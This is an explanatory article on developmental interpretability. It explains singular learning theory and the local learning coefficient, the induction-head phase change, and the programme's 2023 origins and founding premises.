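# Developmental interpretability: its origins and research agenda

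## Training, loss landscapes and singular learning theory

Developmental interpretability studies a neural network's internal structure by examining how that structure forms during training. A small group of researchers proposed it under that name in July 2023. They used the term more narrowly, for work that uses singular learning theory (SLT) to understand what happens during training. SLT is a mathematical theory of learning that Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. The programme therefore draws on both the practice of training networks and a branch of Bayesian statistics that relies on algebraic geometry, two subjects that textbooks seldom cover together.

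### What happens in training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in numbers that encode a text or an image, passes them through a series of layers that multiply, add and transform them, and outputs a prediction. Engineers set the parameters to random values, then run a training procedure that changes them. Because nobody writes the parameters by hand, a trained network can do a task well even though the people who made it cannot say how.

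The loss used in training is a single number that measures how bad a network's predictions are. A language model, for example, predicts the next token (a word or word fragment) in a text. Its loss on one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.6, and certainty gives zero. The training loss is the average over all the training examples. Every setting of the parameters has its own loss, so one can picture the loss as height above a map on which each point is one complete setting. This surface is called the loss landscape. The map has as many dimensions as the network has parameters, so a drawing of hills and valleys is only a rough aid.

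Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard way to lower a network's loss. At each step, the program picks a small random batch of examples and works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss on that batch. It then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. "Stochastic" refers to the random batches, which make training noisy, so the loss can rise for a while before it falls again. During training, researchers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints. Developmental interpretability relies on checkpoints because they let researchers examine the network as it was at step 1,000 or step 50,000.

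Most current language models are transformers, whose characteristic component is the attention head. At each position in a text, a head assigns weights to the earlier positions and carries information forward from the ones with large weights. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, and heads in later layers use the output of earlier ones. A circuit is a group of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

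The induction circuit is a small and much-studied example. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) followed its formation in a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. A head in the first layer records, for each token, which token came before it. A head in the second layer then searches the text for a token whose record matches the current token, and raises the probability that this token comes next. If a text has mentioned "Halley Street" once and "Halley" appears again, the circuit raises the probability of "Street", even when the name never occurred in training.

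We cannot tell from the loss alone which circuits a network contains. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, stress that two networks can do equally well on the training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and that they may then behave differently on new data. Many parameter settings have the same low loss, and SLT describes how these settings are arranged in the loss landscape and how that arrangement affects learning.

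### Bayesian learning and the posterior

SGD has one setting of the parameters at any moment, while Bayesian learning works with a probability distribution over all possible settings. It starts from a prior, which is a distribution over how plausible each setting is before any data arrive, and then reweights each setting by how probable the data are under that setting. The resulting distribution is the posterior.

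The probability that a setting w gives to the whole data set is the product of the probabilities it gives to the individual examples. With the loss defined as above, this product equals exp(−nLₙ(w)), where n is the number of examples and Lₙ(w) is the training loss at w. The posterior is therefore proportional to the prior times exp(−nLₙ(w)). Small differences in loss soon have a large effect on the posterior. If one setting's loss is 0.01 higher than another's, the data reduce its posterior weight relative to the other's by a factor of about 2.7 after 100 examples and about 22,000 after 1,000.

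For a simple model, the posterior narrows smoothly around a single best setting as data accumulate. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) describe this result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. Suppose, for example, that the only parameter is the bias of a coin, and half of the tosses come up heads. After 100 tosses, the posterior is close to a bell curve around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. After 10,000 tosses, the standard deviation is 0.005.

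The theorem holds for regular models. A model is regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and every small change to the parameters alters the predictions to first order. Statisticians express the second condition by requiring that the Fisher information matrix be positive definite. Around the best setting of a regular model, the loss is then shaped like a bowl, rising as the square of the distance in every direction.

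A model that fails either condition is singular, and neural networks fail both. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without effect. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If everything that goes into such a neuron is doubled and everything that comes out is halved, the network still computes the same function. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) note in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that for plain ReLU networks the Fisher information condition fails at every nontrivial setting of the weights. The best settings of such a network form valleys, which may bend or cross, so the posterior cannot narrow to a single point. Researchers in this field use "degeneracy" to mean directions along which the loss hardly changes.

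In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse gives a simple example of how flatness in the loss landscape reduces a network's effective number of parameters. A network with 10 parameters in a one-dimensional flat valley effectively has only 9 there, and the number can differ elsewhere in the landscape. But counting flat directions doesn't account for those that are nearly, but not completely, flat.

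### The learning coefficient

Watanabe's learning coefficient λ measures degeneracy by volume. Take a minimum of the loss and a small tolerance ε, and ask what share of parameter space has a loss within ε of that minimum. Call the share V(ε). As ε goes to zero the share shrinks too, roughly as

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

with c a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. (Algebraic geometers call the same number the real log canonical threshold, and older papers in the field use that name.)

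For example, suppose a model has one parameter, w, which ranges from −1 to 1, and its loss is w². The loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, which is a share √ε = ε^(1/2) of the whole range, so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the share is ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

| Tolerance ε | Share of the range with loss w² below ε | Share of the range with loss w⁴ below ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 32% |
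| 0.0001 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.000001 | 0.1% | 3.2% |

At a tolerance of one in a million, the share of w values within tolerance is more than thirty times as large for the flatter curve. If the loss does not depend on w, the share is 100% at every tolerance and λ = 0.

If a model has d parameters and loss w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d², the settings with loss below ε fill a d-dimensional ball of radius √ε. A ball's volume grows as the d-th power of its radius, so the volume here is proportional to ε^(d/2), and λ = d/2. Near its best setting, any regular model's loss has this same bowl shape, apart from some stretching, which changes the constant c but not the exponent. A regular model with d parameters therefore has λ = d/2, whatever it has learned.

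That stretching makes no difference has a consequence which is easy to miss. A steep bowl and a shallow bowl have the same λ, so λ does not measure curvature, and Hoogland and colleagues advise against picturing it as the breadth of a basin. (The habit is hard to break. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, several of them the same people, draw a low λ as a broad basin.)

When parameters enter the loss in separate terms, their contributions to λ add up. Hoogland and colleagues give the example w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴, where λ = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. The loss w₁² + w₂² with a third parameter that has no effect also has λ = 1. Measured by volume, both three-parameter models behave like a regular model with two parameters. Murfet and colleagues therefore treat 2λ as the effective number of parameters, though they note that it need not be a whole number. If r is the number of independent directions in which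 the loss is quadratic, λ is at least r/2. *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*, a LessWrong post, offers a proof that λ is at most r/2 + (d − r)/4. The example with two fourth powers reaches this upper bound.

In a real network, the parameters of one layer multiply those of the next, so treating the loss as a sum of separate terms is no longer a good guide. The smallest example has two layers of one parameter each, so that the output is w₁w₂ times the input. Suppose the right output is always zero. The loss is then proportional to (w₁w₂)², which is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the minima form two flat valleys that cross at the origin. For loss w₁²w₂² on a square from −1 to 1, the share of the volume with loss below ε is √ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The exponent of ε is 1/2, as for a single ordinary parameter, whereas counting flat directions at the crossing would suggest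 that no effective parameters remain. The crossing adds the logarithmic term.

Watanabe's general law allows for such logarithms:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The whole number m is the multiplicity, which is 1 in the simple cases and 2 at the crossing. The proof uses Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem from algebraic geometry, which guarantees that one can always change coordinates so that the loss becomes a product of powers, however complicated its valleys. The exponents then determine λ and m, which is why λ is always a ratio of whole numbers.

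### What "local" adds

Watanabe's coefficient is defined for a whole model and the data source it has to learn. It depends on volume over all of parameter space, and the most degenerate of the best parameter settings determines its value. This makes it unsuitable for following a network through training, which produces one particular setting after another.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted the definition to a single setting w* by measuring only the volume inside a small ball around it. They call the exponent the local learning coefficient (LLC) of w*. Two solutions within the same network can therefore have different LLCs. A lower LLC means a more degenerate landscape around that setting and, in SLT's sense, a simpler solution. Lau and colleagues also interpret the LLC as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. With an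 LLC of λ = 10, halving the error tolerance leaves about a thousandth of the volume, so specifying the lower-error region takes 10 more bits.

Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates that preserves the loss. Measures of curvature lack this property. For example, if a ReLU neuron's incoming weights are multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weights are divided by 10, the network computes the same function and has the same LLC, but the curvature of the loss landscape changes.

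The LLC's definition requires the setting w* to be a local minimum of the population loss, which is the average loss over everything the data source could produce, not just the sample at hand. It also requires that no equally good minimum inside the ball be more degenerate. Checkpoints from the middle of training rarely meet these conditions. Researchers also can't compute exact values for almost any realistic network, so they estimate the LLC by sampling settings near the checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, a 2023 post by Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden, calls these estimation techniques foundational to the developmental interpretability agenda.

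"Simple" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Partly in reply to Skalse, Lau and colleagues built a one-parameter model whose output is w⁸ times the identity function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. The model computes the identity, a very simple rule, at w = 1 and the lookup table, which has no short description, at w = 0. Yet the squared error near w = 0 grows only as the sixteenth power of w, which gives a learning coefficient λ of 1/16, while near w = 1 it grows as the square of w − 1, which gives λ = 1/2. By this measure the random table is the simpler solution, because the model can implement it in more ways. Lau and colleagues think the example is contrived and suspect that real networks are better behaved, but they present that as a question for research.

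### The free energy formula

The SLT result most relevant here connects λ to the posterior. The posterior probability of a region of parameter space is proportional to the sum of the prior times exp(−nLₙ(w)) over all the settings in it. The negative logarithm of that sum is the region's free energy F, a term from physics; statisticians call it the negative log marginal likelihood. The region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability.

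A rough calculation shows where λ comes in. Let L be the loss at the best setting in the region. A setting whose loss exceeds L by some amount K counts for less by a factor exp(−nK), which is negligible once K is much larger than 1/n. So only the settings within about 1/n of the minimum contribute, and their volume is about (1/n)^λ. The sum is therefore roughly exp(−nL) times n^(−λ). Take minus the logarithm, and the result is

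F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of data points, L is the loss at the best setting in the region, and λ is that setting's LLC. nL is the total error on the data, and λ log n is the penalty for complexity, which is larger for solutions that occupy less room.

The short formula leaves out two terms. One is −(m − 1) log log n, which comes from the multiplicity and grows so slowly that log log n is only 2.6 at a million data points. The other is a remainder that does not grow with n and contains the constant c and the weight that the prior gives to the region. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes a related method for estimating local volume itself, whereas the LLC captures only the volume's exponent. The formula also depends on technical conditions, which hold automatically when the model can reproduce the true source of the data exactly,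 as in many artificial test problems. Lau and colleagues concede that it is unclear how reasonable the central condition is for experiments on real data.

Statisticians had long used a similar formula, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), in which the penalty is (d/2) log n. For a network with a million parameters and a million data points, the penalty is about 6.9 million. Even if the network beat a trivial model by a full unit of loss on every example, its advantage would be only 1 million, so it would still score worse under BIC. Murfet and colleagues point out that this argument is mistaken because the derivation of BIC assumes a regular model. Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) introduced a replacement that also matches the free energy for singular models. With λ in place of d/2, the penalty can be far smaller, so a very large network can still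 have a low free energy. When the model can reproduce the true source exactly, λ never exceeds d/2.

### A worked example

Suppose a network's loss landscape contains two regions that could each account for the data. The best setting in region A has loss 0.05 and λ = 10. The best setting in region B has loss 0.04 and λ = 40, so B is more accurate but A is simpler. We treat the two losses as fixed and use natural logarithms.

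| Data points n | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | More posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 + 92 = 592 | 400 + 368 = 768 | A |
| 31,000 | 1,550 + 103 = 1,653 | 1,240 + 414 = 1,654 | about equal |
| 100,000 | 5,000 + 115 = 5,115 | 4,000 + 461 = 4,461 | B |

With 10,000 data points, the posterior is concentrated almost entirely in A, although B has the lower loss. B's accuracy advantage is 0.01n, while its complexity penalty is 30 log n, which grows much more slowly. The two are equal when n / log n = 30 / 0.01 = 3,000, at about n = 31,000.

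The change is also abrupt, because posterior odds depend on the exponential of the difference in free energy. At 30,000 data points the odds are above 10,000 to 1 for A, and at 32,000 they are above 6,000 to 1 for B, so under 7 per cent more data moves nearly all of the probability from one region to the other. The terms that the short formula leaves out would change where the switch happens without preventing it. If they differed by 10 between the regions, the crossing would move by roughly 1,100 data points. In practice the measured losses would also fluctuate as new data came in.

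SLT calls such a switch a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing at a particular temperature. Near the critical number of data points, the posterior is concentrated in both regions, and as data is added, probability shifts from one to the other without passing through the settings in between. Regular models have no such trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, because every minimum has λ = d/2. The penalties therefore cancel, and which minimum the posterior favours depends only on the losses and the slowly growing remainder. A singular model may go through a series of phase transitions, each to a solution with lower loss and a higher LLC. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) describes the posterior as jumping at critical sample sizes.

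This result is about Bayesian learning. In the example, the number of data points n increases, and at each n the posterior covers the whole parameter space. SGD instead moves a single parameter setting step by step, and the formula has no term for training steps. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters SGD finds are not necessarily the ones with the highest posterior probability. Lau and colleagues write that the LLC's role in favouring some solutions over others has a rigorous basis only in the Bayesian case, though they suspect it applies to SGD as well. Elliott and colleagues still treat the link between Bayesian transitions and the stages observed in SGD training as a conjecture.

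## Where the idea came from and what the name covers

Developmental interpretability began when two groups of researchers met. By 2023, both had reason to care how Bayesian transitions relate to training. One group worked on mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer what a network computes, and had seen language models change abruptly partway through training. The other worked on SLT, which predicts abrupt changes, but few people had used it to study real networks.

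### Induction heads and the bump in the loss

The best-known abrupt change involves the induction circuit. For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training. The group had already worked out from the weights nearly everything that one- and two-layer attention-only models compute. Larger models were too complicated for that, so the group looked at when structures formed, much as a neuroscientist might learn about part of the brain by watching it develop.

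An induction head is the second head in the circuit and does the copying. Olsson and colleagues could not trace the copying through the weights of a large model, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. They gave each model a random string of tokens twice in a row. A head counts as an induction head if, on the second pass, it attends to the token that came next on the first pass and raises that token's probability. A random string has no grammar or common phrases, so only the repetition can help predict the next token.

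They then measured in-context learning, meaning how much better a model predicts when it has more of the text to go on. Their score is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts. Up to about 2.5 billion tokens of training, the score was below 0.15. By 5 billion it had reached roughly 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training in models of many sizes. Because the loss is a logarithm, a score of 0.4 means a model typically gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. For the large models, the period between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens was only 1 or 2 per cent of training.

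Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss curve also has a small bump there, where the loss falls more steeply than just before or after. Most new abilities, such as arithmetic, affect too few tokens to show on that curve. One-layer models, which have no earlier head for an induction head to build on, had no bump and never became very good at in-context learning.

The change shows up in single words too. Olsson and colleagues took the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* and compared a model's predictions at the start and end of the window. The name Dursley recurs throughout the paragraph, and the later checkpoint did far better on the last token of "The Dursleys". But it did worse on the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs" and the model now put too much probability on "Dursley" following again. A mechanism that copies whatever followed a word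 the last time it appeared would produce both the improvement and the mistake.

Timing alone cannot establish a cause, so the researchers also intervened on the models. In one experiment, they altered the architecture so that a head could mix information about each token with information about the one before it, which normally takes a separate head in an earlier layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner than usual. In another experiment, removing individual heads from trained models showed that almost all the in-context learning in small attention-only models depended on induction heads.

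The case is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues removed no heads from their full-scale models, and they had only about 15 checkpoints to compare, so a coincidence in time is less surprising. They also offer another explanation, that the models may be learning to combine layers in general at that point and induction heads may be only one of several results. Two years later, in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) still called the timing an interesting coincidence and wrote that researchers knew relatively little about how these heads emerge.

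Olsson and colleagues called the episode "the phase change" and compared it to melting ice. It is a training transition, visible across checkpoints of a single network, and their evidence for it does not involve a posterior.

In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, the post that launched the programme, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) list four more works that excited them for similar reasons. Anthropic studied a toy model of superposition, in which a small network stores more features than it has neurons. McGrath and colleagues studied how the game-playing program AlphaZero acquired its knowledge of chess. Michaud and colleagues proposed that networks acquire skills in discrete units, so a smooth loss curve could be the average of many small jumps. Simon and colleagues studied stepwise learning in self-supervised networks, which train on data without labels.

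Neel Nanda, one of the main contributors to the induction-head paper, had gone further and conjectured that "phase changes are everywhere". The five works are strong evidence that abrupt changes occur, but they were hand-picked and don't show how much of a network's learning happens abruptly.

### From Watanabe to the 2023 summit

Watanabe developed SLT as a theory of statistics, and some of the people who brought it to deep learning were drawn to it by the mathematics. One of them, Daniel Murfet, is an algebraic geometer who had also worked on mathematical logic and connections with string theory. In an interview for *Embryology of AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he recalls following deep learning as an outsider until he came across Watanabe's work. He was intrigued that a very deep part of algebraic geometry was central to Bayesian statistics. He also knew that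 people were dissatisfied with existing theories of deep learning, and as a geometer he was tempted to try this one. He became concerned about AI safety only some years later.

In 2020, Murfet and others at the University of Melbourne, including the statistician Susan Wei, made the case for SLT to deep learning researchers in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*. Early in 2023, Jesse Hoogland wrote posts that introduced the theory to people working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Liam Carroll's sequence of posts, *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, explained it to the same readers at greater length and included a post on how SLT describes phase transitions.

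The two communities then held a joint meeting, the first Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit, which produced more than 20 hours of recorded lectures. Watanabe gave the keynote address and, by the founders' account, explained that phase transitions of the posterior dominate learning in neural networks. This would have sounded familiar to anyone who had read the induction-head paper. As the founders admitted, it was still a conjecture that the abrupt changes seen in training are transitions of this kind.

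Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and Stan van Wingerden published their post on 12 July 2023 to mark the end of the summit. It names the programme and defines it in one sentence: "Developmental interpretability studies how structure incrementally emerges through phase transitions during training." Hoogland and Murfet later helped found Timaeus, the research organisation most closely associated with the idea.

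Hoogland's recollection in The Cognitive Revolution interview suggests that the theory came before the interest in development. His group was looking for ways to apply SLT to real networks, and developmental interpretability was one of the first they came up with. It appealed to them because a training run might contain far fewer important changes than the network has parameters. The founders therefore set out to find a particular kind of change, rather than to explain observations they already had, so it mattered a great deal whether real networks change in that way.

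### Earlier calls to study development

In a footnote to their post, the founders say that the basic idea of studying how structure develops is not new, and they credit Naomi Saphra, whose proposal they describe as much the same.

In her doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, *Training Dynamics of Neural Language Models*, Saphra (2021) objected to the practice of examining only fully trained models. She compared it to the belief, held in Europe for centuries, that a nesting bird was honoured to find a cuckoo's egg and fed the chick out of Christian hospitality. It is hard to see that the bird is being tricked without knowing how the cuckoo's behaviour evolved. Similarly, a pattern inside a trained network may look like part of how the network works when it is left over from an earlier stage of training, or is a side effect that doesn't affect the output.

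Most of the thesis concerns LSTMs, a type of language model that was common before transformers. Saphra found that these models learn short sequences first and build longer ones out of them. Networks trained for different tasks also began with very similar representations of words, which became less similar as training continued.

She also discussed "phase transitions" in training, two years before the founders did. One of her examples comes from computer vision, where Achille and colleagues had trained image classifiers on blurred pictures and then switched to sharp ones. If the blurring lasted too long, the networks kept classifying blurred images well and sharp ones badly, even after training on the sharp images to convergence. Such a network would be hard to explain without knowing about its early training.

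Saphra brought the argument to a wider audience in 2023 with her essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient. She advises running any analysis of the final model on several earlier checkpoints too, and gives an example from her own work. She and her co-authors had trained text classifiers repeatedly from different random seeds, and the results fell into clusters that behaved differently on new data. They suspected that each cluster was a separate basin of the loss landscape in which training could get stuck. But one cluster might just have been the slower runs, which would join the other with more training. The checkpoints mostly supported the first explanation. Models at the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, although some others moved to the better cluster.

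Saphra acknowledges in the essay that causal claims still require experiments and that some simple claims, such as which inputs activate a neuron, can be made without studying the model's training history.

The founders saw Teehan and colleagues, like Saphra, as forerunners. They quote the group's 2022 complaint that too little research dealt with how functional units emerge inside large language models, and its call for work on how the models' internal structure changes during training. An older influence was the French mathematician René Thom. In *Structural Stability and Morphogenesis* he tried to give a mathematical account of how living things acquire their form, including how gradual changes in conditions can lead to sudden changes in shape. The founders call his research programme inspiring, if controversial, and expected it to inform their own.

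The name comes from developmental biology, which explains a grown organism by the key steps from the embryo onwards. Saphra, by contrast, models her approach on evolutionary biology and holds that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of SGD, as Quanta Magazine (2025) reports. Evolution explains leftovers and accidents, so the comparison suits a warning against neat explanations. Embryos of one species pass through recognisable stages in much the same order each time, and the founders hoped to find similar regularity in networks. Neither comparison is evidence that networks develop this way. In her thesis, Saphra avoided a third comparison, between language models and children learning to talk, because she did not want to make claims about cognition.

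In the comments under the 2023 post, a reader raised the comparison with Saphra. Hoogland replied that the main difference was the founders' emphasis on phase transitions as SLT describes them. He said that one of the first things they would do was study behaviour across checkpoints, as Saphra had proposed, to find out whether such transitions exist.

### The narrow and the broad sense

The narrow sense of the name, found in that reply, covers work that uses singular learning theory (SLT) to define and detect the changes it studies. The broad sense covers any study of how a network's internal structure forms across checkpoints.

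Kendiukhov's *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the name in its broad sense, for the study of how mechanisms form, evolve and stabilise during training. The field's typical methods are tracking circuits and probing. Probing means training a small classifier to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal activity. Kendiukhov credits the field's theoretical foundation to the mechanistic interpretability work of Chris Olah and colleagues at Anthropic, whereas the founders would have named Watanabe.

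One line of research in the review fits Kendiukhov's sense of developmental interpretability but not the narrow one. It studies the circuits that form when a language model learns new facts. A circuit takes shape quickly at first, but it is unstable and inefficient. After a certain point its layout settles, and further training mostly refines the weights within it. Facts that relate to something the model already represents fit into circuits more efficiently than entirely new ones. For this work to fit the narrow sense, researchers would have to show, for instance, that the LLC changes when the layout settles.

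A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is closer to the founders' usage. It describes developmental interpretability as a research orientation that takes a learning-theory perspective and tries to formalise how representations and capabilities emerge. It gives the local learning coefficient as the classic example, but also lists checkpoint analysis as a method alongside singular learning theory.

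Barez and colleagues, who include Saphra, also identify a separate orientation called Interpretability Across Time. It aims to predict a model's properties before training ends and to intervene before unwanted behaviour develops, whereas they describe developmental interpretability as primarily seeking to explain. They place the work of Singh and colleagues on how induction heads form among the foundations of Interpretability Across Time, although its subject would fit either heading.

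This division by aim fits the founders poorly, because in 2023 Hoogland and colleagues already hoped to prevent dangerous capabilities from forming, or to abort training when they detected the relevant transition. The programme's choice of theory distinguishes it better from its neighbours, and also affects what counts as success. A circuit that forms gradually, with no marked transition, counts as a discovery in the broad sense of the name, but the founders listed as one risk to their own agenda that most structure might form this way.

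### Finished networks and "learning mechanics"

Both senses differ from mechanistic interpretability as most researchers practise it. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, write that the field aims to specify a network's computation completely, potentially as explicitly as pseudocode. Its units of analysis are features (the basic things a network represents internally) and circuits. Researchers usually look for them in a network that has finished training. Kendiukhov compares this to studying the anatomy of a mature organism, and developmental work to embryology.

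The boundary between developmental and mechanistic interpretability is not sharp. Olsson and colleagues regarded their induction-head study as mechanistic interpretability, and much of it examines training. The survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez and colleagues includes the developmental approach. The founders of developmental interpretability wanted to change the habit of starting from the finished network.

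One reason Murfet gives in the interview concerns sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's internal activity into features that people can read. He admires the work, but he knows of no mathematical theory that connects those features to the data or the training process. It is therefore unclear how much of an interpretation still holds if developers train the model further. By his account, Olah answered that further training probably reuses the existing features and circuits. Murfet finds this reasonable and consistent with Anthropic's experiments, but doubts that checking case by case can give the level of assurance that safety may require.

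Another neighbouring approach is also concerned with theory but uses different mathematics. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a theory they call learning mechanics. It would start from the rules of training and predict quantities such as a network's performance and the overall statistics of its weights and representations. They want learning mechanics to relate to mechanistic interpretability as physics relates to biology. They also borrow Saphra's line about evolution, and hope that their theory will play the role of evolution for the mechanisms inside networks. Jamie Simon and his co-author Eric Michaud had led works that were on the founders' 2023 list of motivating examples.

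The induction circuit would be a reasonable subject for any of these approaches, but the questions would differ.

| Approach | A typical question about the induction circuit |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability of a finished network | Which heads belong to the circuit, and what does each compute? |
| Developmental interpretability, broad sense | At which checkpoints does each head appear, and in what order? |
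| Developmental interpretability, narrow sense | Does the LLC change when the heads form, and does SLT account for the change? |
| Learning mechanics | Given the data, the architecture and the training rule, can one calculate when the circuit will form? |

Simon and colleagues write that developmental interpretability shares their goal but uses different tools. The difference matters because learning mechanics starts from the training rule itself, and so avoids the gap between SGD and the posterior. The tradeoff is a narrower scope, since its fully solvable cases are mostly simplified systems such as deep linear networks, which leave out the nonlinear steps between layers. Simon and colleagues expect that working up to large language models will take considerable time. SLT applies more widely, since it covers singular models in general, including transformers.

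The two programmes also concern different properties of the loss landscape. Simon and colleagues report that, for several versions of gradient descent on the full data set, researchers could model the whole path of training on realistic networks as a smooth descent with an added penalty on curvature. The LLC does not measure curvature.

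## The 2023 founding argument

The SLT and alignment summit ran from 19 June to 1 July 2023, and the Topos Institute (2023) hosted its first week of live-streamed tutorials. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, the founders trace developmental interpretability to Murfet's earlier plan to apply SLT to alignment. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), a podcast interview, Murfet recalls that he said no when Gietelink Oldenziel first asked whether the theory could help with alignment.

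The founders' argument comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Neural networks go through transitions during training.
2. Researchers can detect these transitions.
3. The transitions are likely to be similar from one network to another.
4. They are phase transitions in SLT's sense.
5. Enough of a network's structure forms in them to make them a good basis for organising interpretability.

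Conclusion: by following the transitions one at a time and putting together what each contributes, researchers can explain the finished network.

The founders' confidence in these claims varied widely. They presented the existence of transitions as fact, the link to SLT as a conjecture, and the claim about structure as a working hypothesis, and they called the conclusion a hope.

### The support for the premises

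The founders' evidence that transitions exist came from the induction-head study and the four other works they had picked out. They added that the literature on other kinds of transition was even broader, and mentioned abrupt changes that appear as models get larger. Researchers find those changes by comparing separate networks of different sizes, so the changes provide little evidence about what happens within one training run.

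The argument that transitions in neural networks could be detected came from physics. Iron loses its magnetism above about 770 °C. As hot iron cools towards that temperature, its susceptibility, or response to a weak outside magnetic field, grows without limit. Below that temperature, the atoms' magnetism lines up across large regions of the metal. This kind of divergence and large-scale order is typical of second-order phase transitions. Hoogland and colleagues reasoned that divergences would make transitions in networks easy to spot, and that the order, perhaps in the form of circuits, would make them worth finding.

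SLT offered two quantities to measure, the learning coefficient and the singular fluctuation. The singular fluctuation reflects how much the predictions for each example vary among parameter settings drawn from the posterior. The founders did not yet know how to devise finer measures, and one of the central questions in their post was which susceptibilities to measure during training.

Even the learning coefficient was hard to estimate. Murfet told AXRP that he had at first been extremely pessimistic about estimating it in models with a hundred million parameters, because nobody can accurately sample the posterior of a large network. By May 2024, his colleagues had obtained fairly accurate local estimates at that size, but only in deep linear networks, for which the mathematician Miki Aoyagi had worked out the true values. For language models, the true values are unknown. Murfet thought the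 estimates for those models were probably wrong in absolute terms, though he trusted their rises and falls more. That may be enough for detection, which requires only that the estimate change when the network does.

The founders used a comparison with biology to support the premise that transitions are similar across networks. Every mouse is unique, but the organs of all mice fit together in the same way, and without that regularity there could be no science of biology. They argued that interpretability needs a similar regularity in networks. Physics has a precise version of this idea, in which materials with nothing obvious in common can follow the same mathematical laws near a second-order transition and are grouped into universality classes. The founders thought it natural to connect universality in physics with similarity across networks, and listed how the two are related as another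 open question. They offered no evidence from networks for the premise. Murfet later mentioned on AXRP that models of different sizes, and separate training runs, seem to learn similar representations.

The physics does not fit SLT as neatly as the post suggests. In a comment on Timaeus's October 2023 announcement, Murfet explained that the Bayesian transition is first-order, a jump like the freezing of water. Diverging susceptibilities and universality classes belong to second-order transitions. This matters little for detection, since a jump is also easy to see, but it weakens the argument for similarity between systems. The temperature at which a liquid freezes and the heat it gives off depend on the details of its molecules, so a first-order transition in one system is a poor guide to the next.

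The founders conjectured that most of what deep learning researchers call phase transitions are phase transitions in SLT's sense. But a training run resembles a single particle, and they conceded that physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition for one particle. They were still optimistic because the two kinds of transition have a common cause in the geometry of the loss landscape, which shapes both the path of SGD and the posterior. They had checked the details by hand in one case, Anthropic's toy model of superposition, and asked whether a precise general relationship exists. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed the post more than a year later, thought this relationship deserved a closer look.

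Part of the programme could survive if the conjecture turned out to be false. Murfet pointed out on AXRP that the LLC has a sensible meaning without the posterior, since it describes how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. If the LLC changes whenever other methods show structure forming, researchers can use it without proving that SGD behaves like Bayesian learning. But they would lose the explanation for those changes, because without the conjecture there is no reason to expect SGD to trade accuracy against complexity as the free energy formula describes.

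The argument depends mostly on the premise that enough structure forms in transitions. The founders believed that enough of what a network knows arises this way for transitions to be "a valid organizing principle for interpretability", though they did not believe that all of it does. They made testing this an immediate priority. They sounded bolder in their Manifund proposal, where they said they had both empirical and theoretical reasons to believe that transitions dominate training. By October, Timaeus said the strongest critique it knew was doubt about how common transitions are and whether they make a good target for alignment.

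The loss curves of large language models are an obvious reason for doubt, because they mostly fall smoothly, without the plateaus and drops that one might expect from transitions. In the AXRP interview, Murfet answers that a large model learns many things at once. If one structure has stalled while the model is still memorising the names of US presidents elsewhere in the network, the overall loss keeps falling and the plateau is hidden. On this view, most transitions are confined to some of the weights or some kinds of data. Only a change that affects nearly everything, such as the start of in-context learning, would be visible in the overall curve.

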